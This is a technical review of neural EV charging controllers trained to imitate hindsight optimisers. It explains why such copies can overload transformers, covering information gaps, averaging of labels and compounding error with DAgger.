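# Reliability and safety of electric vehicle charging controllers trained to imitate an optimiser

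## The charging problem and the grid limits

An electric vehicle charging controller is software that sets how much power each plugged-in car may draw, updating it every few minutes as cars come and go. This is simple for one car on a strong connection, but harder when many cars share a transformer with nearby houses, because the transformer cannot supply every charger at full power and the operator often does not know when the drivers will leave. Optimisation software can work out good schedules for such a site, and engineers can train a neural network to copy those schedules and issue its own commands in milliseconds. However, this training does not guarantee that the network will keep transformers and cables within their limits.

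The number of electric cars is growing fast. More than 20 million were sold in 2025, a quarter of all new-car sales, and the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) projects 23 million for 2026. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 sales surged in Europe, Australia and Korea, while demand weakened in China and the United States. According to the IEA, about 5% of the world's cars are now electric. It estimates that more than 43 million private charging points and 7 million public ones serve them, and that owners charge at home or at work almost 75% of the time.

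Electric vehicles use a modest share of all electricity, but where and when they charge causes problems for the grid. They could use more than 1,500 TWh a year by 2035, which would add about 4% to world demand. In the Netherlands, transport used 4 of the country's 116 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to ElaadNL's *Outlook Mobiliteit 2026* (2026), a forecast from the Dutch grid operators' research centre.

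### Charging sessions and the evening peak

A charging session is one car's stay at a charger, described by the arrival time, the departure time and the energy the car needs. For example, a car might arrive at 18:00, leave at 07:00 and need 22 kWh. A normal Danish home charger gives 11 kW, as Rikke (2026) explains on a consumer site in *Elbillisterne overbelaster rutinemæssigt deres stikledninger*. At that rate, the car needs two hours of charging during its thirteen-hour stay.

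The other eleven hours are slack, which a scheduler can use by starting later, charging more slowly, or both. In *Press Start to Charge*, Ghahtarani, Cousineau and colleagues (2026) study home charging under a central scheduler. Each session runs without interruption at fixed power, and the scheduler chooses only when during the stay it starts. Other models let the power change from one interval to the next. Public charging usually leaves less slack, because the next driver is waiting for the spot.

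Without a scheduler, the slack goes unused. Drivers come home, plug in and start cooking, as Englebert describes for the Dutch broadcaster EO, and their charging adds to the evening's household load. Stedin, a grid operator in the west of the Netherlands, called for public chargers to be switched off everywhere between 16:00 and 21:00. A milder scheme began on 12 November 2026 in three Dutch regions. The grid operator announces where and when the local network is too busy, and the charging company then slows or pauses its chargers there. Drivers can opt out in most cases, according to Auto24's *Зарядки електромобілів сповільнюватимуть через перевантаження мережі*, a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

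Moving charging to the night can also overload the grid. Denmark has more than 740,000 electric cars, and so many of them charge at nearly the same time at night that the network company Trefor El-net has warned of local overload. *Skruer på prisen* (Stenvei, 2026) reports that the company will raise its network tariff between midnight and 03:00 by over 360% from 1 January 2027. The aim is to push charging later into the night, and the Danish network companies' trade body considers the whole present pricing model outdated, according to *Prisen på grisen betyder noget* (Stenvei, 2026). Every car receives the same price signal, so if enough drivers follow it, the peak moves to the cheap hour.

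### Which limits matter

Charging hardware can enforce some limits itself, such as the maximum current of a charger or of a station with several ports. It enforces both in the simulations in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026), a study of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. If a controller commands full power on both ports of a station of about 11 kW, the station scales the two commands down to fit its limit.

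No such mechanism protects the transformer. One of the two test sites has 20 chargers of 11 kW behind a transformer with a limit of 42 kW, so the chargers could together draw 220 kW, more than five times the limit. Real networks do have fuses and other protection upstream, but these work by cutting the supply, which causes the kind of outage the operator wants to avoid.

The power available to the controller for charging is the headroom, which is the transformer's limit minus all load other than cars. Headroom changes throughout the day as household demand reduces it and rooftop solar generation increases it. During a demand-response event, when the grid operator asks for lower load, the transformer's limit also drops. At the 42 kW site, it fell to between 20.4 and 38.0 kW, depending on the day. If household load alone exceeds the lowered limit, headroom is zero and no charging decision can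 remove the overload.

The feeder, the cable that runs from the transformer past the houses, has its own current rating. Current also lowers the voltage along the cable, so heavy charging at the far end of a street can pull the voltage there below its permitted band while the transformer still has spare capacity. A controller that monitors only the transformer will miss this. The connection to a single house can also limit charging. Rikke notes that an 11 kW charger takes 16 of the 25 amperes on a normal Danish connection, which leaves 9 for everything else.

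### What an overload does

Current heats a transformer's windings. The insulation around them, typically oil-soaked paper, breaks down faster as it gets hotter, and the damage is permanent. Repeated overloads therefore shorten the transformer's life, and a severe one can damage parts immediately and leave the street without power.

Heat takes time to build up, though, because the oil and metal have to warm first. Loading guides such as IEC 60076-7, the international standard for oil-filled transformers, therefore permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how warm the transformer already is. Fifteen minutes above the rating may have almost no effect after a cold afternoon with a light load, but may cause damage after a hot afternoon near full load.

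Researchers who compare controllers mostly use something simpler. They add up the energy above the limit over a day:

overload (kWh) = sum over all intervals of max(0, load − limit) × interval length

The maximum with zero means that spare capacity at 03:00 does not cancel an excess at 19:00.

Suppose a 42 kW transformer carries 25 kW of household load, leaving 42 − 25 = 17 kW of headroom. Four cars plug in and draw 11 kW each, 44 kW in all, so the overload is 44 − 17 = 27 kW. If that lasts 15 minutes, the day's overload total rises by 27 × 0.25 = 6.75 kWh.

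A transformer that runs 5% above its limit for three hours, an excess of 2.25 kW, accumulates 6.75 kWh of overload. A much shorter overload at 64% above the limit can give the same total. Winding heat grows roughly with the square of the current, so there is no reason to expect the same wear from both. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues say their kWh figure is only a proxy for thermal stress, since their model leaves out hot-spot temperature, the duration of each overload, weather and ageing. A fall from several kWh a day to almost nothing is still good evidence of less stress. A small difference between two controllers is weak evidence, and is easier to interpret alongside the largest single excess in kW and the number of overloaded days.

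The overload in the example is also avoidable. If each of the four cars needs 22 kWh, 17 kW of steady headroom can deliver the total of 88 kWh in a little over five hours, with each car charging at 4.25 kW. Real chargers often adjust current in steps. Orfanoudakis, Robu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for large-scale coordination of electric vehicles*, give the settings of a common type as 0, 6, 8 and so on up to 32 amperes. On a three-phase connection, 6 amperes is about 4.2 kW, so four cars just fit within the headroom and a fifth would have to wait.

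### Ways to decide who charges when

Fixed rules need the least computation because their arithmetic is trivial. The simplest rule lets every car charge as fast as possible and only needs to know which ports are occupied. Round-Robin charges cars in turns. In the version that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use, the number of cars in each turn is the power the operator has planned for the interval divided by the rating of one port. Neither rule takes the transformer into account, although an engineer could add a cap. Earliest Deadline First ranks cars by departure time and Least Laxity First ranks them by remaining slack, so both need information from the driver.

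Model predictive control (MPC) optimises charging over the coming hours, applies the first decision, then repeats the process with fresh data at the next step. A major advantage is that the engineer can write the transformer limit into the problem as an explicit constraint. MPC needs a forecast of household load, as well as drivers' departure times and energy needs, which operators of public chargers rarely know. The computation also grows with the number of chargers.

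Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error on a reward, with no expert to copy. It produces a neural controller, a network that turns the latest measurements into charging commands in a single pass. Most of the work happens before deployment, in a simulator. Ghahtarani and colleagues point out that such training needs a lot of interaction and can be unstable. It is also unsuitable for real equipment, since the learner in the study by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues overloaded transformers while it explored.

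Imitation learning also produces a neural controller, but trains it to reproduce the decisions of an expert, here an optimiser. The optimiser runs offline on recorded or simulated days, so it can be slow and can use information that is unavailable in live operation. The method needs an expert that makes good decisions and training days that resemble those in live operation. Once trained, the network needs only the same types of measurements it received as inputs during training.

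### Speed and missing information

Charging companies typically have to update their charging decisions every five minutes. Dutch operators told Orfanoudakis and colleagues that their current methods struggle with more than a few hundred cars at a time, while demand is heading for thousands. In a simulation with 500 charging points, MPC took about five minutes per step, the whole interval between decisions, while controllers trained by reinforcement learning took less than a second. One such controller, built by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, needed 2.3 milliseconds for 600 ports on one thread of a laptop processor. Controllers of similar size trained by imitation should be about as fast, since a network's running time depends on its size rather than how it was trained.

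The five-minute figure deserves some caution because it comes from a problem in which cars could also feed power back to the grid and the operator sought the highest profit. With charging only, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues could write a whole day at 600 ports as a convex quadratic program, which solvers handle well, and solving it took 0.18 seconds on average. However, the solver received the entire day's data in advance, including every arrival and departure.

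That schedule is a hindsight optimum, the best schedule possible with full knowledge of the day. A real-time controller has to be causal, meaning it uses only the information available when it makes each decision. At a public charger, the link between car and charger transmits neither the battery level nor the departure time. Suppose two identical cars arrive at 18:00 and one of them will leave at 19:00. The hindsight schedule charges that car first. Without information from the drivers, a causal controller has no basis for choosing between them, however much computing power it has.

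At some sites, missing information may be a bigger obstacle than computation. A fast controller is still useful when cars arrive and leave unannounced at hundreds of chargers, because it can respond to each change immediately instead of relying on a forecast that the last departure has just made wrong.

### Three ways to fail

A controller can break the grid limit, leave drivers short of energy, or do badly on whatever the operator wants to optimise, such as cost or a smooth load. Avoiding one of these failures is weak evidence that a controller avoids the others. The 42 kW site is a good example because Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues ran every controller there on the same 100 simulated days.

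Charging as fast as possible served drivers almost perfectly but overloaded the transformer on 63% of days. Constrained policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning baseline, never overloaded it because it delivered only 12 kWh a day, compared with 123 kWh for Round-Robin. The researchers attributed this failure to their configuration, not to the method.

That baseline still scored 0.69 out of 1 for driver satisfaction. The score compares each car's battery level at departure with the level the driver expected, which in these simulations is a full battery. A car that arrives 70% full and receives nothing therefore scores 0.7. A high average can also hide shortfalls for individual cars. Round-Robin's mean score was 0.974, yet one car in eight left with less than 95% of the expected charge.

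The site operator's own objective was setpoint tracking, which means following a power profile bought a day ahead. The main controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, kept overload close to zero and satisfaction at 0.985, but its tracking error was 22% larger than Round-Robin's. The hindsight optimum had no overload, higher satisfaction and a smaller tracking error than either, so all three aims could be met together on these days with advance knowledge of the day.

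Ghahtarani and colleagues instead aim for a small gap between the busiest and quietest time slots in the total charging load. This is a sensible goal for a utility planning its capacity, but it does not by itself protect any particular transformer, because the total load across a city can be flat while one street is overloaded.

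## Training a controller to copy an optimiser's schedules

Pilát (2021), in *Training Electric Vehicle Charging Controllers with Imitation Learning*, used an optimiser to work out how fifty cars should have charged over a past month. He then trained a very small neural network to make the same decisions without the optimiser's knowledge of the future. The aim was to keep the neighbourhood's total load flat, and the trained networks did this well. But the optimiser's problem contains no grid limit, and a network trained this way can cause overloads that the optimiser would have avoided.

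### From evolved controllers to copied ones

Three years earlier, Pilát had trained similar controllers without an expert in *Controlling the Charging of Electric Vehicles with Neural Networks* (2018). Each house had its own small network, which set the car's charging speed every 15 minutes. Drivers entered their departure time when they came home. One type of controller used only this charging request and the household's electricity use, while another also received the neighbourhood's total load. Neither type sent data out of the house, because a charging request reveals when people are at home.

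An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES set the network's weights. It generated 16 variations of the weights, simulated the neighbourhood with each one, and moved towards those that gave the flattest load. It did this 250 times, so training took 4,000 simulations of the same fifteen days in January 2015. In a test on three weeks of March data from Texas homes, the load peaked at 135 kW without any cars, 194 kW when cars charged at full speed on arrival, and between 137 and 151 kW with the evolved controllers.

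One event in the test shows that many copies of a controller on the same network can cause a spike in load by reacting at the same time. Around noon on 15 March, household load dropped briefly and then rose quickly. The controllers reacted to the drop by charging faster, so the total load spiked when household load rose again. Pilát suspected that controllers with only household data were less synchronised, because they have no input in common.

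He ended the 2018 study by proposing that a network learn directly from a solver's answers. For a past period, all the loads and charging requests are on record, so a solver can calculate the best charging speed for every car at every step. Lopez, Gagne and Gardner (2019) published an early version of this idea in *Demand-Side Management Using Deep Learning for Smart Charging of Electric Vehicles*. They computed the cheapest charging decisions for historical sessions with dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long sequence of decisions into smaller problems. A deep network trained on those decisions then chose when to charge in real time, without knowing future prices or car use, and often came close to the lowest possible cost. Their aim was to lower each vehicle's energy cost rather than to limit the load that vehicles share.

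### The optimiser's problem

Pilát's 2021 study extended the idea to a whole neighbourhood. The expert solves this problem for a period that is already over:

minimise the variance over t of [ B(t) + sum over i of rᵢ(t) ]

subject to: sum over t of rᵢ(t) = Rᵢ, for every session i

and 0 ≤ rᵢ(t) ≤ Mᵢ, while car i is plugged in

Here B(t) is the household load in time step t, and rᵢ(t) is the charge that session i receives in that step. Rᵢ is the charge the car needs before it leaves, and Mᵢ is the most it can take in one step. The problem is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective contains squares and the constraints are linear, and it is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. Solving it for fifty cars and three months of data took minutes.

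The households and cars use the same total energy whatever the schedule, so minimising the variance is the same as minimising the sum of the squared loads. Raising the load from 100 to 101 kW adds 201 to that sum, while raising it from 50 to 51 kW adds 101. The optimiser therefore moves charging from the evening to the night. This also reduces energy losses in the network, which grow with the square of the load.

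The program has no transformer or feeder limit. Every schedule must meet the driver's need, which is a hard constraint, but the grid's need is only an objective. If the cars need more energy than the transformer can safely supply, the solver still returns a schedule that overloads the transformer. A hard limit would make the problem infeasible in that case, and someone would have to decide which drivers get less energy than they need.

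Leaving the capacity limit out of the optimiser's calculation may do little harm to its schedules when there is enough capacity, since a flat load also has a low peak. The omission is more of a problem when the limit changes, as in a demand-response event, because the optimiser keeps to the same schedule.

### What the network receives and learns

Every time step in which a car still needs charge gives one training example. The inputs are what the controller could have known at that moment, and the label is the charging speed in the optimal schedule, as a fraction of the car's maximum. Training is then ordinary regression, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the label.

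Five inputs describe the household's electricity use. Three give the relative change since the previous step, one hour ago and three hours ago. The fourth shows where current use falls between the lowest and highest values of the past 24 hours, and the fifth is current use divided by the 24-hour average. Controllers with neighbourhood data receive the same five measures for the total load.

Ten more inputs describe the charging request. They include the shares of energy and time remaining, the constant charging speed that would finish exactly on time, the length of the request and whether it is a weekend. The current time and the departure time each enter as a sine and a cosine, so 23:59 and 00:01 give almost the same values.

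All the load inputs are relative. They show whether the neighbourhood is near its highest load of the past day, but not whether that load is 60 or 110 kW. Even with perfect labels, the network would have no measure of how close the transformer is to its limit. The controller that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning has this information, because its inputs include each transformer's loading and the lowest limit over the coming intervals.

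Pilát's network has a single hidden layer of 5 or 50 neurons and outputs a number between 0 and 1. With 20 inputs and 50 neurons, it has about 1,100 weights, few enough for a cheap chip inside a charger.

Finally, a clamp keeps the network's output within two bounds. The upper bound stops the battery from overcharging. The lower bound is the slowest charging speed that still allows the car to finish on time. Suppose a car on a 3 kW charger needs 5 kWh and has four half-hour steps left. The last three steps can deliver at most 4.5 kWh, so the car must receive at least 0.5 kWh in this one, which requires a speed of 1 kW. If the network outputs less, the clamp raises the command to 1 kW.

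The clamp guarantees that every car gets its charge, provided the charger is fast enough. Pilát removed the roughly 0.6% of requests that no controller could have met. But the clamp does not account for the grid. If the network postpones too much charging, many cars can reach their lower bounds on the same night, and the clamps will then make them all charge at once. Pilát tested the extreme case, a baseline that always charges at the lower bound, and its load peaked at 128.7 kW, 17% above the peak of the optimal schedule.

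### The test on a hundred homes

Pilát simulated 100 homes, 50 of which had an electric car. He trained the networks on data from January 2013 and tested them on data from March 2013. Because training starts from random weights, he trained each variant ten times and averaged the results. The table shows the main averages, including those for a controller evolved with the 2018 method on the same data.

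| Controller | Standard deviation of load (kW) | Lowest load (kW) | Highest load (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | 7.98 | 53.2 | 110.1 |
| Best copy, with neighbourhood load | 9.56 | 50.3 | 111.3 |
| Best copy, household data only | 10.02 | 48.9 | 110.8 |
| Evolved, with neighbourhood load | 10.16 | 46.3 | 112.7 |
| Each house optimised separately in hindsight | 14.81 | 44.1 | 117.3 |
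| Constant speed for the whole stay | 18.47 | 43.9 | 126.5 |
| Full speed on arrival | 31.47 | 25.6 | 168.7 |

The best controller trained to copy the optimiser cut the standard deviation from 31.47 to 9.56 kW, compared with 7.98 kW under perfect knowledge of the month. It also did slightly better than the evolved controller, and training took minutes instead of an hour and a half. Missing information and imperfect copying both contribute to the remaining gap from the perfect-knowledge result, and this test does not separate their effects.

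The copy with only household data did much better than a schedule that optimises each house separately, even though that schedule is computed with full knowledge of the house's future. This is probably because the network learned from a schedule for the whole neighbourhood, so it could take account of when the other houses usually use little electricity without any signal from them. This knowledge is only useful while the neighbours keep to their habits.

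The result is good evidence that a tiny network can flatten a load, but much weaker evidence about whether it can prevent overload, because the simulation has no transformer limit to violate. The simulated chargers were also slow. At 3 kW each, fifty cars can add at most 150 kW. At 11 kW, a common home rating today, they could add 550 kW, and each mistake could be almost four times as large.

Consumption in the simulated households also probably varied less than in real ones. For the 50 homes without cars, Pilát multiplied the average consumption of 450 London homes by 50. Averaging over so many homes removes much of the random variation that 50 real homes would show. The driving data came from the United States, and Pilát lists the mismatch with the London data as a limitation.

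### Smoothing schedules that are equally good

The optimal schedule is often not unique. Suppose two cars are plugged in for the same two time steps. Both could charge at half speed throughout, or one could charge at full speed in the first step and the other in the second. The total load is the same, so which schedule the solver returns depends on details of the software. A network may then have to learn from labels that jump between zero and full speed for no visible reason.

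Pilát's remedy was to add a smoothing term to the objective:

variance of the total load + λ × S

S is the mean squared change in charging speed between consecutive steps of a session, summed over all sessions. The factor λ sets how much smoothness counts. With λ = 0.1, the network's mean squared error on held-out January data fell from about 0.004 to 0.002. For a 3 kW charger, this means the typical error fell from roughly 0.19 to 0.13 kW.

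Smoothing did not make the load any flatter. With 50 neurons and neighbourhood data, the load's standard deviation was 9.76 kW with smoothing and 9.64 kW without it. The smoothed schedule was slightly worse than the optimum (8.16 kW instead of 7.98 kW), and Pilát thinks this outweighed the benefit of more accurate copying. Weaker smoothing (λ = 0.01) gave the best result of any copy in the table, 9.56 kW, but the improvement over the unsmoothed version was smaller than the variation between runs.

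Convexity may be another reason. In a convex problem, the average of two optimal schedules for the same day is also optimal. A network that averages labels that jump between such schedules therefore charges both cars at about half speed, which is a good schedule. Smoothing makes the labels easier to predict, but the jumps it removes did little harm.

A controller that averages equally good schedules can go wrong when those schedules consist of yes-or-no choices. Suppose a car whose charging can't be interrupted could start equally well at 22:00 or 02:00, with another car taking the remaining slot. The average start time is midnight, which may be the worst time of all. *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) describes this as a general problem with networks trained on squared error, since the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

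In the smoothing experiment, the peak load also varied widely between runs of the λ = 0.1 variant. It averaged 113.7 kW over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.4 kW. The hindsight optimum peaks at 110.1 kW, and almost no controller went below that, so the spread must come mainly from runs with much higher peaks. Nine runs near 111 kW and one near 138 kW would give about these figures. A variant with 5 neurons and no smoothing had a similar spread.

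These ten networks had the same design and training data, and differed only because of randomness in training. Pilát optimised the standard deviation of load, which was almost identical across the ten, so it would hardly have revealed a bad network. An operator would install only one network, so the average peak over ten is of limited use. Since training takes only minutes, it makes sense to train many networks and compare their peaks on separate data before choosing one.

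### The information gap

The optimiser computes each schedule with hindsight, but the network can use only the information available when it acts. Two days can therefore give the network identical inputs but have different labels, and no amount of training will let it predict both labels correctly.

In a small example, time is divided into one-hour slots and 8 kW is available for charging. Car A is plugged in for two slots and needs 7 kWh. On half of all days, car B is plugged in for the second slot only and also needs 7 kWh, so it must charge at 7 kW.

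On days with car B, the expert gives car A 7 kW in the first slot and nothing in the second. The load is then 7 kW in both slots. On the other days, it gives car A 3.5 kW in each slot. Both schedules keep the load flat and below the limit.

In the first slot, the network cannot know whether car B will come. If it outputs a kW, its expected squared error is

½ (a − 7)² + ½ (a − 3.5)²

which is lowest at a = 5.25, the average of the two labels. The network therefore gives car A 5.25 kW every day and leaves 1.75 kWh for the second slot. When car B arrives, the load is 1.75 + 7 = 8.75 kW, which is 0.75 kW above the limit.

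| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 with car B | Slot 2 without car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on days with car B | 7 kW | 7 kW | – |
| Expert, on other days | 3.5 kW | – | 3.5 kW |
| Network | 5.25 kW | 8.75 kW | 1.75 kW |
| Rule: 6 kW first | 6 kW | 8 kW | 1 kW |

Every label in the training data was feasible, and the network learned them as well as possible, but it still overloads the grid on half of all days. Pilát's clamp would not help, because in the second slot both cars are at their lower bounds and the clamp requires the full 8.75 kW. More training data would not help either, because 5.25 kW is the correct output for the training objective.

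A causal controller could have avoided the overload. If car A always receives at least 6 kW in the first slot, it needs at most 1 kW in the second, which leaves enough capacity for car B. To follow this rule, the controller only has to know that car B might come, so it doesn't need a forecast.

By Pilát's objective, however, the rule is worse than the network. The squared loads of the two slots add up to 68.5 on an average day with the 6 kW rule and to 67.4 with the network. In this example, 5.25 kW is the best choice any causal controller can make on that objective. Averaging suits a quadratic objective because being slightly too high on some days and slightly too low on others adds little to the sum. With a limit, a low load on one day does not make up for exceeding the limit on another. This difference may be part of the reason why Pilát's copies flattened the load so well, and it makes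 their success weak evidence that they would respect a limit.

The danger also depends on how often car B comes. If it comes on a share p of the training days, the network gives car A 3.5 + 3.5p kW in the first slot. That reaches the safe level of 6 kW only if p is at least 5/7, or about 71%. Below that share, overloads get larger as car B comes less often, though they happen on fewer days. If car B comes on one day in ten, car A gets 3.85 kW in the first slot, and the load on the day car B comes reaches 10.15 kW.

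Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result that if an expert has information the learner lacks, a learner that imitates it perfectly responds to each observation with the average of the expert's behaviour over all the situations that look the same. Their result averages the probabilities of discrete actions, so in the example the learner would choose 7 kW or 3.5 kW at random with equal chances. It would overload the grid less often, on a quarter of all days, but the load on those days would reach 10.5 kW.

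One of their examples shows why caution is hard to learn from such an expert. An agent faces four doors. The first has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and these are reshuffled every time. The expert knows where the large reward is and always opens that door. A learner that copies it without knowing this picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code, but the expert never demonstrates this because it doesn't need to. Similarly, the charging expert has no reason to leave a margin for car B, since it always knows whether car B will come.

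Robotics and games researchers have discussed this problem for years. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) treats it as established that a learner copying a better-informed teacher can learn only the statistical average of the teacher's actions, and can be strictly worse than the best controller with the learner's inputs. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off in simulated walking tasks. Copying a better-informed expert takes less computation than reinforcement learning without the extra information, but it has well-documented failure modes.

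How much this matters for charging depends on what the network can observe. Pilát's controllers receive their own car's departure time, which removes much of the uncertainty. At a public charger, the connector may report only that it is free, that a car is accepting power, or that a car is connected but no longer accepting power. More situations then look the same to the network, so it averages over a wider range of labels.

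### Which experts researchers copy now

Many recent studies still use a hindsight optimum as the expert. Ghahtarani and colleagues compute it with an integer program that, unlike Pilát's, contains a hard capacity limit. Even the corrections in their DAgger training assume that future arrivals are known. The hard limit makes every label feasible, but the two-car example shows that the trained network can still exceed the limit when the future is uncertain.

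Orfanoudakis, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *A graph neural network enhanced decision transformer for efficient optimization*, trained a sequence model with squared error on schedules from the commercial solver Gurobi, among other data. In one of their examples, the optimiser mostly uses full power, while the trained model sets levels in between. They describe this as a more refined approach. Averaging would also produce intermediate levels, but they did not test that explanation.

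*Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series in Battery Energy Management* (2026) describes the same practice for battery systems in buildings. A solver computes schedules for historical data offline, and a network then learns to imitate them without using a forecast. According to the paper, controllers that receive only the current load, solar output, price and battery level have little basis for anticipating changes. Recent history and forecasts can give a car-charging controller some of the information it lacks, but not all of it, because car arrivals are partly random.

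Another option is to copy an expert that has no more information than the network. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) does this for power systems that combine renewables, storage and a generator, but not electric vehicles. The researchers run an MPC as the expert on randomly chosen operating conditions and train the network to reproduce its first decision from the same inputs. The expert therefore has no extra information that the network would have to average over.

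Some experimental evidence supports this choice. In a simple navigation game, Weihs and colleagues found that learners did better with teachers whose view of the world was closest to their own. However, the copy also inherits the weaknesses of the expert's forecast. In the two-car example, an MPC that plans for the average arrival would make the same mistake as the network. To avoid this, the MPC would have to plan explicitly for the day when car B comes.

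A network can produce infeasible schedules even when it has the same information as the optimiser. In *DCLEVERNET*, Alshehhi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on optimal solutions to a booking problem. Drivers submit their requests in advance, so the network has the same data as the solver. They point out that ordinary approximation errors may still cause a network's predictions to violate the capacity limit, so they added a step that turns its output into a feasible schedule.

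Some researchers copy simple rules instead of optimisers. In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026), a language model produced control policies for a home where the car can also sell power to the grid. The policy that only imitated a hand-written rule matched the rule's behaviour to 92% but earned only 76.6% of its profit. As in Pilát's smoothing experiment, the copy's accuracy was a poor guide to its performance. The policy also reproduced the rule's conservative behaviour and missed chances to sell more power when prices spiked.

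A controller could also be trained to copy Round-Robin, and Orfanoudakis and colleagues include its schedules in their training data because charging companies commonly use it. Operators know how it behaves, and it doesn't use information about the future, so the controller can have the same information as the method it copies. But Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues call it "established, not safe", and a perfect copy would also ignore the transformer's limit.

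## How small copying errors build up over a day

A network can match an expert's decisions closely on recorded days and still run a site badly. The situations in the training data all result from the expert's decisions. Once the network is in control, its decisions determine how much energy each car still needs a quarter of an hour later, when it decides again. Small errors can therefore lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the network has no examples to follow and may make larger errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, similarly concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up.

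### A steady error and the last hour

Suppose 100 cars are plugged in for the same eight hours and each needs 16 kWh. The expert charges every car at 2 kW throughout, so the load is a constant 200 kW. A network that always outputs 1.8 kW is off by only 0.2 kW, about the typical error of Pilát's network before smoothing. After seven hours, it has delivered 12.6 kWh to each car. The remaining 3.4 kWh has to fit into the last hour, so the load jumps to 340 kW.

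That figure assumes something corrects the schedule with an hour to go. Pilát's clamp would act later, because it raises the charging speed only when a car would otherwise miss its deadline. With 11 kW chargers and quarter-hour steps, it would act only in the final quarter-hour, when each car still needs 2.05 kWh. All the cars would then charge at 8.2 kW, and the load would reach 820 kW.

Random errors of the same size do far less harm. If each car's charging speed is equally likely to be 0.2 kW too high or too low in every quarter of an hour, most of the errors cancel out. The load in the last hour then typically differs from 200 kW by only about 3 kW. The mean squared error is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it to tell which kind of network they have, but they can use the average signed error.

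A perfect score on the expert's data does not show which rule a network has learned. In this example, every car in the data is exactly on schedule and the label is always 2 kW. A "constant" network that outputs 2 kW whatever its inputs are and a "pacing" network that divides the remaining energy by the remaining time would both fit the data without error.

Suppose the operator pauses all charging for the first hour. The constant network then charges each car at 2 kW and leaves 4 kWh per car for the last hour, when the load reaches 400 kW. The pacing network raises each car's charging rate to 16/7 ≈ 2.3 kW, and the load stays at 229 kW. The training data give no reason to prefer the pacing network, because they contain no car that is behind schedule.

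Pacing also reduces the effect of a steady error. If a network decides once an hour and always charges 10% more slowly than the pace required at that point, it leaves 2.6 kWh per car for the last hour, compared with 3.4 kWh without pacing. The load then rises to 257 kW instead of 340 kW, though even 257 kW may be too much for the transformer.

### The bound for plain copying

Researchers call this build-up compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it can grow with the square of the number of decisions. Suppose every step costs between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the T steps on the expert's own days. Then

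cost of the network ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

A network that agrees with the expert 99% of the time (ε = 0.01) could, in the worst case, overload the transformer for up to 0.01 × 96² ≈ 92 more quarter-hours a day than the expert would. A day has 96 quarter-hours, so the transformer could be overloaded almost all day.

The square arises because an early error can affect the whole day. An error rate of 1% gives an average of 0.96 errors per day, and each can spoil up to 96 steps, so the upper limit is about 92 spoiled steps per day on average. The damage reaches that limit only if the errors come at the very start of the day and the network never recovers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to examples with this quadratic growth, so no one can rule it out without further assumptions.

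Most cases should be milder. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is about 35 units when the network never recovers and 0.96 units when it recovers immediately each time. The error rate on the expert's data is 1% in all of these cases, so being able to recover reduces the loss far more here than a slightly better fit would.

### Training on the network's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper proposed two training methods in which the network gradually takes over from the expert. Ross and colleagues then introduced a simpler one, DAgger, which works as follows:

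1. Run the expert, record its decisions and train a network on them.
2. Run the network and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

The expert can make some of the decisions in the early rounds. Otherwise a poor first network may fill the training data with situations that a better one would never reach. At the end, the engineer keeps the network that did best in validation.

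In the example with 100 cars, the network that always outputs 1.8 kW would leave each car 5.2 kWh short after six hours, with two hours to go. The expert's label for that state is 2.6 kW. After a few rounds, the data contain many cars behind schedule, each with a label above 2 kW. The constant network no longer fits these data, but the pacing network does.

Ross and colleagues prove a different bound for a network that has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself:

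cost of the network ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost over a day is at most about 1 unit. If one wrong decision can ruin the whole day even when the expert takes over, u is 96 and the bound is 92 again.

The size of u depends on how much slack remains. If the 100 cars charge at 1.8 kW for 15 minutes, they fall 5 kWh behind in total. The expert can make this up by raising the total load by 0.6 kW if seven and three-quarter hours remain, but must add 20 kW if only 15 minutes remain. DAgger is therefore likely to help most with overnight charging and least at busy public chargers, where cars have little time to catch up.

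DAgger's guarantee has the same form, plus a constant. It assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. It applies only to the best of the networks trained over those rounds, which is one reason to validate them all. The error rate may be higher than with plain copying, because one network has to fit the expert's answers in many more situations.

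### When longer days do not make it worse

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain copying can often avoid the quadratic growth. Their analysis looks at whole days instead of single steps. The network and the expert go through the same situations until their first disagreement, so the chance that a day contains a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. If that chance is 5%, the expected extra cost is at most 5% of 96, or 4.8 units.

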